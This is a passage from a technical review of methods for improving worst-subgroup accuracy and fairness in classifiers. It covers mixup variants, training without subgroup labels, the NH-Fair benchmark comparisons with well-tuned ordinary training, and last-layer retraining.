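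The measure is also very sensitive to chance in small groups. If a group has thirty people, splitting them between training, validation and test data and then into ten bands of probability leaves perhaps one person in a band. If the classifier gives that person a 65% chance of having a job and the person has none, the violation is 0.65, however good the classifier is. Averaging over 40 datasets and ten trials reduces this noise, but improvements of 1% to 3% remain weak evidence. A well-calibrated classifier can also have a high error rate in a group whose outcomes are hard to predict. The study therefore gives reason to avoid applying Fair Mixup to many small groups, but much weaker evidence that plain mixup reduces worst-subgroup error.

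### Interpolation for text classifiers

Averaging two sentences word by word makes no sense, so text methods blend the vectors that a language model computes from them. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, present such a method, InterpoLL. A small language model first marks the training examples it gets wrong as the minority. During training, each majority example's representation $z_i$ becomes

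$$(1-\lambda)z_i+\lambda z_j$$

where $z_j$ comes from a random minority example with the same label and $\lambda$ is uniform between 0 and 0.5. Minority examples stay as they are.

Unlike LISA's symmetric weights, these weights do not cancel the shortcut. In the Waterbirds coding, a blended majority example would have an average background of +0.5 for waterbirds and −0.5 for landbirds, which halves the original link between background and bird type. Korakakis and colleagues found that these weights worked better than weights spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. They suggest that larger shares of the minority example prevent the model from learning the majority well. Adding majority features to minority examples instead lowered accuracy on the minority.

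Their main tests used BERT, a language model from 2018. The table includes HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which many shared words do not reliably mean that one sentence follows from the other, although they usually do in MultiNLI. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Training | MultiNLI, usual test | HANS | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.9% | 62.4% | 85.2% | 63.5% |
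| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| Plain mixup | 84.7% | 69.3% | 84.9% | 66.9% |
| LISA | 84.5% | 72.2% | 84.4% | 70.7% |
| InterpoLL | 84.6% | 75.6% | 84.7% | 73.9% |

InterpoLL improved accuracy on the hard cases the most and lowered average accuracy by at most half a point. On a third dataset, of abusive tweets, average accuracy fell more, from 81.3% to 78.8%, while minority accuracy rose from 35.6% to 61.2%. InterpoLL's lead over LISA may be smaller than the table suggests, since Yao and colleagues reported 72.6% for LISA on CivilComments with a smaller language model. InterpoLL also raised average accuracy on five tests of unusual cases by 5 to 7 points in eight larger models. The largest has 3 billion parameters, and all eight date from 2018 to 2020, so it is unclear how much today's models would gain.

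Plain mixup helped the minority here, as it did on CivilComments in Yao and colleagues' experiments, but it hurt the minority on Waterbirds and CelebA. The difference may arise because blending representations distorts examples less than blending pixels, or because the shortcuts in text are weaker. No experiment so far has distinguished between these explanations.

InterpoLL's reported robustness to wrong labels is hard to believe. When Korakakis and colleagues made 5% of the training labels wrong, ordinary training's accuracy on the usual MultiNLI test fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, while InterpoLL's fell only to 64.8%. The drop for ordinary training is surprisingly large. In Zhang, Cisse and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, replacing 20% of the labels with random ones raised ordinary training's final error only from 5.6% to 16.6%. Mixup's final error was 6.4% with the same share of random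 labels, so blending appears to protect against wrong labels, but the size of InterpoLL's advantage needs confirmation.

### Blends that match no real case

A blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure, which the classifier will never see in use. This need not matter if training on blends still produces the right rule, but sometimes it produces a wrong one. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives an example with inputs of −1, 0 and 1 and correct outputs of 1, 0 and 1. The rule $y=x^2$ fits all three. But an equal blend of −1 and 1 has an input of 0 and an output of 1, while the correct output for 0 is 0. As a result, $y=x^2$ is no longer the best rule for the blended data.

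*GenLabel* (2022) finds a similar collision in a three-point classification problem. The collision moves the best value of the classifier's single parameter from 1/2 to 7/16. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) shows that mixup fails to minimise error on the original examples in some datasets, but succeeds under mild conditions.

Choosing pairs with the same label does not prevent collisions, since −1 and 1 have the same output in the example. The same could happen with patient data. Very low and very high blood potassium levels are both dangerous, but a blend of one patient of each kind has a normal level and the label "dangerous". If low levels were typical of sick patients in one group and high levels in another, LISA's same-label rule would produce such blends systematically. Navarro and colleagues' use of nearest neighbours reduces the risk because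 a contradictory case is less likely to lie between two nearby ones.

Categorical columns cause a related difficulty. In the blend at the start of this section, a column that records sex as 0 or 1 would contain a value such as 0.3. The problem is worse for occupation, because if a program stores occupations as numbers, the average of codes 10 and 50 may be the code of an unrelated job. The income data that Halevy and colleagues used have 531 occupations and 223 places of birth. The usual remedy, which Chuang and Mroueh applied to Adult, is a separate 0-or-1 column for each category. A blend can then be 70% nurse and 30% driver, which refers to the right jobs but does not describe a real person. Navarro and colleagues round the label and the sensitive attribute to a whole value but leave the other features blended.

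Blending may add little new information when a subgroup is very small. In one full pass of same-label blending on Waterbirds, about 1,060 waterbirds on water are blended with only 56 waterbirds on land, so each of the 56 appears in about 19 blends. In one of Navarro and colleagues' simulations, ten source cases produced 610 new rows, or 61 each. Because the partner and the mixing weight vary, the network never sees exact copies, which probably makes memorising harder than it is under simple reweighting. But the Waterbirds blends all reuse the same 56 birds on land, and if one of those has the wrong label, as Jo and colleagues found for some images in this dataset, the error spreads to every blend that contains it.

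Recent image generators offer a way to add realistic cases instead. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, take a usual image, such as a landbird on land, and have a generator replace the bird with a waterbird while keeping the background. They compare the results with published figures for LISA on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs in which the surroundings are the shortcut:

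| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 42.2% | 67.0% |
| LISA | 89.2% ± 0.6 | 89.3% ± 1.1 | 59.8% ± 2.3 |
| Generated images | 93.0% ± 0.1 | 85.8% ± 1.4 | 81.2% ± 0.2 |

Generated images gave higher worst-group accuracy than blending on two datasets. Blending did better on CelebA, where the generator's helper program often failed to find the hair it was supposed to change. LISA's result on MetaShift is lower than that of ordinary training, though the two figures come from different papers. Realistic images can also be incorrect examples. Yazdan Parast and colleagues discarded 924 of the 2,412 images they generated for Waterbirds, and without this filtering worst-group accuracy was 91.3%.

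## Choosing the subgroups, and training without subgroup labels

Group DRO, fairness constraints and LISA all start from a list of subgroups and a record of which training cases belong to each. Developers often lack that record. Law or privacy may prevent a company from recording race, and labelling is expensive if someone has to mark every identity that an online comment mentions. The methods differ in what they need:

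| Subgroup labels needed | Methods |
|---|---|
| Training cases | Group DRO, constraints and penalties, adversarial debiasing, LISA |
| Validation cases only, to choose settings | Just Train Twice |
| Validation cases only, to fit the last layer and choose the model | ProME |
| None | Ordinary training, plain mixup, adversarially reweighted learning |

Most methods in the first row also use validation cases with subgroup labels to choose their settings. Beutel and colleagues found that an adversary can learn from a few hundred labelled people. Group DRO, by contrast, needs a subgroup label for every training case. Even a developer who trains without subgroup labels needs some labelled test cases to check whether the worst subgroup improved.

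### When the grouping misses the cause

Choosing men and women as the subgroups may not fix a performance gap between them, though a developer who sees the gap will probably make that choice. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* describes a real case in which a chest X-ray model did better for one sex and balancing the training data by sex did not help. The model was using chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and these appeared at different rates in men's and women's images.

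The researchers recreated this pattern in four datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Even or odd | Background colour | Digit colour |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | Smiling |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Mention of gender | Mention of religion |

In the training data, the shortcut pointed to the right label for 95% of one group of the second attribute and 80% of the other. In the test data it was right only half the time. The researchers tried 15 groupings with Group DRO and with resampling, which draws equally from every subgroup. The table gives the accuracy for the worse-served group of the second attribute, averaged over both methods and all four datasets:

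| Subgroups used in training | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Shortcut attribute alone | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, label and second attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

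In the CheXpert version, for example, the second row means grouping patients by sex to help the worse-served sex. On average, this left the worst group's score about a point lower than ordinary training did. The standard deviations are around two points, so these figures strongly suggest that the wrong grouping doesn't help the worst group, but only weakly suggest that it does harm. The evidence that it harms overall performance is somewhat stronger. The paper reports that grouping by the second attribute alone lowered test AUROC in 10 of 16 experiments. Those experiments also covered two methods that change the model instead of the weights.

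For example, a training set might have 1,000 cases, 500 from each group, with the shortcut failing for 25 cases in the first group and 100 in the second. If the developer reweights the two groups, the shortcut still works for 95% of one and 80% of the other. If the developer groups by shortcut and label instead, the 125 exceptions get the same total weight as the other 875 cases, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

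The paper measures how close each grouping can bring the training data to the test data, in which all eight combinations of label, shortcut and second attribute are equally common. If $p_j$ is the share of combination $j$ after reweighting, the published figures correspond to

$$D=\sum_{j=1}^{8}\frac18\ln\frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

The distance is 0.527 for the original data and for every grouping that ignores either the shortcut or the label. Grouping by both reduces it to 0.113. It doesn't reach zero because 100 of the 125 exceptions come from the second group, so upweighting them creates a new imbalance. Adding the second attribute to the grouping removes that imbalance too. Across the datasets, the distance correlated strongly with test performance (absolute coefficients of 0.73 to 0.97).

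A developer must know the shortcut and the make-up of the test data to calculate the distance. However, the right grouping still helps when many of the subgroup labels are wrong. With half of the shortcut-and-label subgroup labels corrupted, worst-group accuracy was 74.1%, still higher than with ordinary training. Randomly splitting each subgroup in two also made little difference. The researchers advise against intervening when nobody knows whether the recorded attributes are related to the bias.

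### Which subgroups respond to more data

Rebalancing can also be pointless because a model learns as much about one subgroup from another subgroup's cases as from its own. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (first released in December 2025) tested this by fine-tuning models on 11 mixes of two subgroups, ranging from 0% to 100% of one subgroup, with the total number of cases fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether the mix contained no older patients or only older patients. A skin-lesion model, by contrast, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not been fine-tuned on any images from that source.

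A subgroup's original share of the data did not predict these differences, but its separation from the other subgroup did. The researchers measured separation by the total variation distance between the two subgroups' representations among cases with the same true label. Suppose that this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, and that a developer trains two final layers on different mixes. The paper's bound for the accuracy on subgroup $a$ is

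$$|\text{Acc}'_a-\text{Acc}''_a|\le 2\varepsilon+|\text{Acc}'-\text{Acc}''|$$

where the terms without a subscript are overall accuracies. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the overall accuracies differ by one point, changing the mix can alter the subgroup's accuracy by at most five points. The bound needs positive labels to be equally common in both subgroups. Otherwise two classifiers with the same overall accuracy could differ within a subgroup simply because one says "yes" more often.

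For example, a network that sorts coloured digits into even and odd must recognise the digits but doesn't need their colour. It separated digits above five from those below about twice as much as it separated red digits from green ones. Removing one colour from the fine-tuning data had little effect, while removing the high or low digits sharply reduced accuracy on the removed digits.

The pattern also held for two chest X-ray foundation models, each pretrained on more than a million images. Separation was greatest for imaging attributes such as the angle of the X-ray. Balancing the data by these attributes raised average subgroup accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. A developer could therefore measure separation on a modest labelled sample before paying to label or collect more data, although small samples tend to exaggerate separation.

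The evidence that separation *causes* the sensitivity is weak. A penalty that reduced separation by about 13% also reduced the accuracy slope from 0.01 to 0.00, but there was little sensitivity to remove. The main experiments also kept the total number of cases fixed and varied how they were split between subgroups, so they do not show what happens when a developer adds data.

### Intersections and small subgroups

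Checking attributes in combination can reveal a problem that doesn't show up when each is checked separately. A lender might approve men and women at the same rate, and each racial group at the same rate, yet reject most women from one minority. But each added yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of subgroups, so five attributes make 32. In a dataset of 10,000 cases, a subgroup with a 1% share has only 100. If a fifth of those have positive labels, the classifier has 20 positive examples to learn from, and fewer once the developer sets some aside for validation and testing.

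Real data can be far sparser. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 1,994 US communities with 18 sensitive attributes. These attributes define 262,144 possible subgroups, but only 1,180 occur in the data, and all but five of those contain at most 1% of the communities. The Adult dataset with four attributes has 16 subgroups, and only two are that small.

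For a collection of $M$ subgroups, they show that the gap between fairness in the sample and fairness in the population is roughly of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{n_{\min}}}$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest. Going from 32 subgroups to 1,024 raises this by about 41%, whereas cutting the smallest subgroup from 100 cases to 25 doubles it. Size is therefore the main difficulty, and Kim and colleagues enforce fairness only for subgroups above a chosen size, together with the larger groups that one or two attributes define.

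Training a separate adversary for each subgroup would be slow, so the method uses one for all of them. At each step, training finds the weighted combination of group memberships that is easiest to predict from the classifier's score, then adjusts the classifier to make that prediction harder. On the communities data, this gave a better trade-off between accuracy and equal positive rates for single attributes than two other methods.

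The method offers little protection to the smallest subgroups because the paper's measure of subgroup fairness multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of the data. A gap of 50 points in a subgroup with a 1% share counts as half a point. Lowering the size threshold did not guarantee fairness for small subgroups, so the developers recommend a moderate threshold.

### Upweighting a first model's mistakes

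Without subgroup labels for the training data, a developer can look for cases that ordinary training serves badly. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, do this in two stages:

1. They train an ordinary model for a limited number of steps and collect the training cases that it gets wrong, the error set $E$.
2. They train a new model with each case in $E$ repeated $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times.

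The second stage minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i\in E}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

The first model's training has to stop before the model fits every training example, because the error set would then be empty. On Waterbirds, a model stopped early tends to classify by background, so the error set should contain many waterbirds on land. If the error set held 200 of the 4,795 images and $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ were 50, those 200 would make up about 69% of the second model's training examples.

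Across two image and two text datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The gain in worst-group accuracy closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. But Liu and colleagues chose the length of the first stage, the value of $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data with subgroup labels. They describe those labels as essential.

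Methods that train without subgroup labels can still need them for choosing settings. In a comparison by Luo and colleagues, Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 81.1% on CelebA when the validation data had subgroup labels and 40.6% when they didn't, which is below the 44.6% for ordinary training. Learning from Failure, a related method that trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one, fell from 77.2% to 24.4% without the labels. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, choosing settings by overall validation accuracy removed the benefit of Just Train Twice on every dataset except the digits. On the chest X-rays, its AUROC was 0.734, compared with 0.740 for ordinary training and 0.791 when the developers chose settings with suitable subgroup labels. This happens because the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, so the model with the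 highest average accuracy often uses it.

Some methods avoid this dependence. Luo and colleagues designed SAGE to work without any subgroup labels. It clusters similar images within each class and generates extra images for the rare clusters. It then refits the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of generated images, which replaces labelled validation data. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA.

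### An adversary that looks for high losses

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, use an adversary for a different purpose from adversarial debiasing. It never sees the sensitive attribute. It receives each case's other features and true label, and its output $f_\phi$ sets the case's weight:

$$\lambda_i=1+n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}$$

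Training alternates between adjusting the adversary to raise the weighted loss and adjusting the classifier to lower it. If the adversary's outputs for four cases are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, the weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The 1 added to each weight ensures that every case still counts.

The adversary can help a hidden subgroup only if the features and label partly predict who belongs to it, as a postcode may predict race. The method therefore relies on proxies, which are usually a concern in this field. Lahoti and colleagues got the best results with a linear adversary, which can raise the weight of a broad region of cases but can't single out scattered ones. This gives some protection against focusing on outliers, but performance still declined when the labels were noisy.

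The method was tested on Adult, law school records and COMPAS, without subgroup labels even for validation. The AUROC of the worst-served group improved on all three, and overall AUROC improved on two. AUROC measures ranking, so these gains do not show that the group's error rate fell at any particular threshold.

Another approach requires knowing only a minimum subgroup size. If every subgroup has at least a share $\alpha$ of the $N$ cases, no subgroup's average loss can exceed the average of the $N\alpha$ highest losses. Lowering that average therefore lowers an upper bound on the worst subgroup's loss. Li, Yao and colleagues, in *Alpha and Prejudice*, point out that researchers can estimate $\alpha$ with a survey that doesn't reveal anyone's group. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully on tails. On heads, a second toss decides the answer. If 40% of people answer "female",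 the estimated share of women is $2\times0.40-0.5=30\%$.

Training only on the highest-loss cases discards most of the data. Li and colleagues instead weight each case by how far its gradient points in the same direction as the average gradient of those cases, with a weight of zero if it points the opposite way. An easy case can then get a high weight if learning from it also helps with the hard ones. Their worst-group accuracies, for combinations of two sensitive attributes and averaged over ten runs, include:

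| Training | Adult | Law school | COMPAS | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-loss cases only | 69.9% | 57.1% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| Adversarial weights | 76.9% | 75.9% | 56.4% | 90.3% |
| Gradient-based weights | 79.8% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 91.1% |
| Minimax training with subgroup labels | 81.2% | 78.7% | 63.9% | 91.6% |

On every dataset, the gradient-based weights come within 1.5 points of the method that uses subgroup labels, but the comparison leaves out ordinary training. On Adult, Zhang and colleagues' ordinary logistic regression classified 82.6% of men correctly, and men were the sex with the lower accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not split their groups by race, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they raise some doubt about whether any of these methods helped on Adult.

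### Inferred environments

A newer group of methods divides the training data into artificial groups, called environments, and trains a model to do equally well in each. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, build the environments from the network's own representations:

1. They train the network briefly and calculate the average representation of each class.
2. For every training case, they measure how much closer its representation is to its own class's average than to the other's.
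3. They split the cases at the median of this margin. Waterbirds on land should mostly fall in the low-margin half, because the network represents them much like landbirds.
4. They continue training with penalties that grow when the two halves have different losses or would benefit from different scaling of the classifier's scores.
5. They save several versions of the network, refit the last layer of each on validation data with equal weight for every subgroup, and keep the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

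Only the fifth step changes the model with the help of subgroup labels. The published comparison, which takes the other methods' results from earlier papers, gives these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Subgroup labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| Group DRO on inferred groups (XRM) | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
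| Just Train Twice | Validation, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Refitted last layer only | Validation, to fit and choose | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| ProME | Validation, to fit and choose | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Group DRO | Training, and validation to choose settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

ProME has the highest average, but on Waterbirds it is only 0.2 points ahead of refitting the last layer. Wang and colleagues' own tests suggest that the environments contribute little there. Before the refit, four variants of the first stage had worst-group accuracies between 69.0% and 81.2%. Afterwards, all four were between 90.3% and 91.6%, including one with no penalty on differences between the environments. Accuracies also converged in a shortened CivilComments experiment, so it is unclear where ProME's large lead on that dataset comes from.

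The median split also isolates exceptions poorly when they are rare. Only 5% of the Waterbirds training images are exceptions, so even if the low-margin half contained all of them, about 90% of that half would be usual images.

Much of the final accuracy depends on having examples from the rare subgroups that the network has not already trained on. When Wang and colleagues refitted the last layer on balanced training data instead of validation data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 73.8%, slightly below the figure for ordinary training. The network had already trained on the 56 images of waterbirds on land, so its results on them were a poor predictor of its results on new ones. On CelebA, whose smallest training subgroup has 1,387 images, the same change lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.8 points.

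## Comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training and simple rebalancing

Most of the evidence for the methods above comes from the papers that introduced them. Developers have much more reason to tune a new method than the ordinary training they compare it with. Suppose worst-group accuracy for both averages 80% across plausible settings, with a standard deviation of two points. If the developers try 20 settings of the new method and report the best, it will score about 83.7% on average, while ordinary training with a single default setting will average 80%. The chosen setting may be better than the others, but the same search would have helped ordinary training just as much.

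Published baselines for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds range from 60.0% to 74.9%, so a new method's apparent gain depends partly on which baseline it is compared with.

Independent benchmarks run many methods under the same conditions to avoid this. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2023) did so for medical images in *MEDFAIR* and found that bias mitigation methods did not significantly improve on ordinary training. Han, Chi and colleagues (2024) did 45,079 training runs for *FFB*, which compares methods that change the training procedure. Tan and colleagues object that FFB mainly covers methods from before 2021 and does too little tuning. A large number of runs does not guarantee a strong baseline if they are spread over many methods and datasets.

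### The NH-Fair benchmark

Tan and colleagues' own benchmark, NH-Fair (February 2026), compares ordinary training with 13 alternatives on seven image datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair or not | Men, women |
| UTKFace | Gender | White, non-white |
| FairFace | Ethnicity (seven classes) | Men, women |
| Facet | Face visible or not | Men, women |
| HAM10000 | Malignant skin lesion or not | Younger, older than about 60 |
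| Fitzpatrick17k | Malignant skin condition or not | Lighter, darker skin |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Land, water background |

Every method started from the same small pretrained network. For each method on each dataset, an automated search tried 100 to 200 combinations of optimiser, learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and the method's own settings. Tan and colleagues then averaged the results over five runs. The whole benchmark took over 10,000 hours of A100 processor time, or more than a year on a single processor.

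The rule for choosing among the trained models has two stages. For ordinary training, it finds the best score $u_a$ that any candidate reached for each group *a* and picks the candidate whose own scores $s_a$ come closest to that ideal:

$$\min\sqrt{(u_0-s_0)^2+(u_1-s_1)^2}$$

Suppose three candidates have accuracies of 90% and 80%, 88% and 84%, and 85% and 85% in the two groups. The ideal is the best accuracy in each group, 90% and 85%. The second candidate becomes the baseline because it is 2.2 points from the ideal, while the others are 5 points away.

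For every other method, the rule selects the model with the smallest gap between the two groups from those that do better than the baseline in both. If there are none, it selects a model that does better for the worse-off group but worse for the better-off one. If there are none of those either, it selects the model closest to the baseline from those that are worse for both groups. In the example, a model with 89% and 86% would be a success, one with 86% and 85% a compromise, and one with 87% and 83% a failure.

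Tan and colleagues chose models using validation data, then checked them on test data. The table gives the number of datasets on which both groups had better test scores than under ordinary training, and the change in the worse-off group's score, averaged over all seven datasets. The score is AUROC for the two skin datasets and accuracy for the other five.

| Method | Better for both groups | Average change for the worse-off group |
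|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 of 7 | +0.7 points |
| FSCL | 4 of 7 | +0.5 |
| LAFTR (adversary) | 3 of 7 | +0.3 |
| Mixup across groups | 3 of 7 | −0.3 |
| Resampling | 2 of 7 | −0.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 2 of 7 | −0.3 |
| Group DRO | 1 of 7 | −0.1 |
| GapReg (penalty on the gap) | 0 of 7 | −0.8 |

RandAugment, the most successful method, applies random changes such as rotations and shifts to the training images. It was not designed for fairness and uses no group labels. Tan and colleagues left out its colour changes, which could have altered skin tone. FSCL trains the network to give similar representations to cases that have the same label but come from different groups.

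RandAugment's benefit is smaller than its perfect record suggests. On HAM10000, the worse-off group's AUROC was practically unchanged, at 84.7%, and on CelebA its accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. The largest gains were 1.8 points on Fitzpatrick17k and 1.4 on FairFace. The gap in accuracy or AUROC between the groups widened slightly on five of the seven datasets, although Tan and colleagues write that this kind of augmentation consistently makes groups more equal. RandAugment tends to help both groups a little and the better-off group slightly more, which is still an improvement by the worst-subgroup criterion.

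LAFTR's average gain comes entirely from Facet, where the worse-off group's accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 64.3% for ordinary training. LAFTR's standard deviation there was 8.6 points, so one or two unusual runs may explain the difference. On the other datasets, LAFTR lowered the worse-off group's score by an average of 0.4 points. It also took about 46% longer per round of training than ordinary training. GapReg brought the groups' predictions closer together, which its penalty rewards, but it didn't improve results for both groups on any dataset.

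Several methods did better in validation than in the test. Last-layer retraining beat the baseline for both groups on all seven datasets in validation but on only two in the test, probably because it fits the last layer to validation data. For other methods too, picking the best of more than a hundred candidates favours those that did well on the validation sample by chance. RandAugment was an exception, beating the baseline for both groups on all seven datasets in both validation and the test.

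Tan and colleagues conclude that most fairness methods do not significantly outperform well-tuned ordinary training. They ranked 13 procedures on each of seven datasets and tested whether the average ranks differed. Two average ranks have to be about seven places apart, out of a possible twelve, for the difference to count as significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss a real advantage. The sizes of the changes are better evidence, since none of the averages in the table moved by as much as one point.

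The benchmark also covers vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Tan and colleagues tested these, including several released in 2025, without further training. On Waterbirds, Qwen2.5-VL 72B reached 91.3% for the worse background, seven points above ordinary training. On CelebA, it reached only 66.0% for the worse-off gender. Llama 4 Scout did best of the large models there, with 80.5%, but ordinary training reached 83.8%. Larger versions were more accurate on average, but the gaps between groups did not reliably shrink. In the LLaVA-1.6 family, the average gap grew from 3.9 points to 7.3 as the model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters. Some of the test images may have been in these models' training data, which would inflate their scores.

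### How strong the tuned baseline was

Even in NH-Fair, ordinary training could have done better. The main search covered two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter updates. In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues tried two more and got these scores for the worse-off group under ordinary training:

| Optimiser | CelebA | HAM10000 | Fitzpatrick17k | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
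| SGD (in the main search) | 83.8% | 84.7% | 88.4% | 83.7% |
| Adam (in the main search) | 82.9% | 81.7% | 87.9% | 84.2% |
| AdamW | 83.3% | 84.4% | 90.5% | 86.3% |
| Adagrad | 83.6% | 82.0% | 90.4% | 87.1% |

No optimiser is best everywhere, so a paper that fixes one for all its datasets weakens the baseline on some of them. The choice of optimiser has a larger effect than most fairness methods. On Fitzpatrick17k, 12 of the 13 alternatives beat the official baseline of 88.4% for the worse-off group, but ordinary training with AdamW would have beaten all but one of those 12. Group DRO's only success in the benchmark was on this dataset, with 90.1%. A lead of one or two points can therefore disappear with a change unrelated to fairness. These figures do not show that ordinary training is superior, since the alternatives might also have gained from a better optimiser.

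Batch size, the number of examples in each update, matters less on most datasets, but on Waterbirds, reducing it from 256 to 128 raised accuracy on the worse background from 84.2% to 87.0%, and increasing it to 1,024 lowered accuracy to 81.4%.

The rule for selecting a model can change which method scores higher. On HAM10000, Group DRO scored 84.0% for the worse-off group and ordinary training scored 84.7%. When Tan and colleagues instead chose both models by their overall validation score, Group DRO scored 85.2% and ordinary training scored 83.6%. Both comparisons used the same pool of trained models.

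Combinations of methods have had little testing. On UTKFace, adding RandAugment to Group DRO raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 91.4% to 92.2%, but RandAugment alone also reached 92.2%. On HAM10000, adding RandAugment to Group DRO made no difference.

### Why Waterbirds flatters the methods

On Waterbirds, 10 of the 13 alternatives in NH-Fair raised accuracy on the worse background. On CelebA, only two raised it for the worse-off gender, both by 0.1 points or less. Tan and colleagues advise against relying on datasets like Waterbirds to evaluate fairness.

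Much of the contrast comes from how the data are split. The link between bird and background is absent from the Waterbirds test images, so a method that weakens it gains accuracy on them. Tan and colleagues split the other six datasets at random, so any link between group and label is as strong in the test data as in training. Weakening that link discards information that still helps, as Jones and colleagues argued about removing group information.

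The Waterbirds validation images are more balanced than the training images, which helps developers choose settings and gives last-layer retraining a balanced sample to learn from. In NH-Fair, last-layer retraining raised Waterbirds accuracy on the worse background by 4.9 points. On the other six datasets, it lowered the worse-off group's score by an average of 1.2 points.

### Three ways to rebalance

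The simplest alternatives to ordinary training keep its loss function and change how much each class or subgroup counts. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, distinguish three versions:

- **Downsampling** discards cases at random until every class is as small as the smallest one.
- **Upsampling** keeps all the cases but draws each class equally often, so cases from a small class come up repeatedly.
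- **Upweighting** draws cases as usual but multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes.

All three also work with subgroups. Downsampling Waterbirds to balance its four combinations of bird and background would leave only 56 images of each, or 224 of the 4,795. Upsampling would keep every image, but each image of a waterbird on land would appear about 21 times in every 4,795 images drawn during training.

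Upsampling and upweighting have the same objective. Suppose that the large class has $n_1$ cases and an average loss of $L_1$, and the small class $n_2$ cases and an average loss of $L_2$. Upsampling minimises $\tfrac12L_1+\tfrac12L_2$. Upweighting minimises

$$\frac{1}{n_1+n_2}\left(n_1L_1+\frac{n_1}{n_2}\,n_2L_2\right)=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\,(L_1+L_2)$$

which is the same quantity multiplied by a constant. In practice the two can behave differently, because upweighting produces occasional large updates and upsampling produces frequent small ones from repeated cases.

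None of the three rebalancing methods (downsampling, upsampling and upweighting) is best on every dataset. Hill and colleagues compared them on four datasets, with three seeds each, balancing classes rather than subgroups. They cite earlier findings that downsampling can substantially lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while upsampling and upweighting can do so on CelebA and CivilComments. In their own results on CelebA, upweighting did very poorly and downsampling did best. They attribute the damage to how a full network trains, since all three methods produce the same class proportions. A developer who tries only one method may therefore wrongly conclude that rebalancing does not work.

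NH-Fair's search included resampling to balance either groups alone or combinations of group and label, but resampling improved results for both groups on only two of the seven datasets.

### Why last-layer retraining works

Last-layer retraining applies the rebalancing to a small part of the network:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, so that the representation no longer changes.
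3. Train a new last layer on cases that the network has not seen.

The best-known version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), uses equal numbers of new cases from every subgroup. The method assumes that ordinary training already produces features for both the bird and the background, but that the last layer relies too heavily on the background.

Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer could raise worst-group accuracy even when the new cases were as unbalanced as the training data. This suggested an easy improvement that needed no group labels. To explain it, Hill and colleagues first hypothesised that long training may shrink the representations of each class towards a single point, an effect called neural collapse. The large subgroups would dominate that point and bias the last layer. Unseen cases would not have collapsed, so retraining the last layer on them could produce a better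 boundary, one that stays as far as possible from the nearest cases of either class.

Hill and colleagues found evidence against this. They measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, which should approach zero if the representations collapse. It did not, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The new last layer was still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. The distance between the boundary and a subgroup's nearest correctly classified case poorly predicted that subgroup's test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

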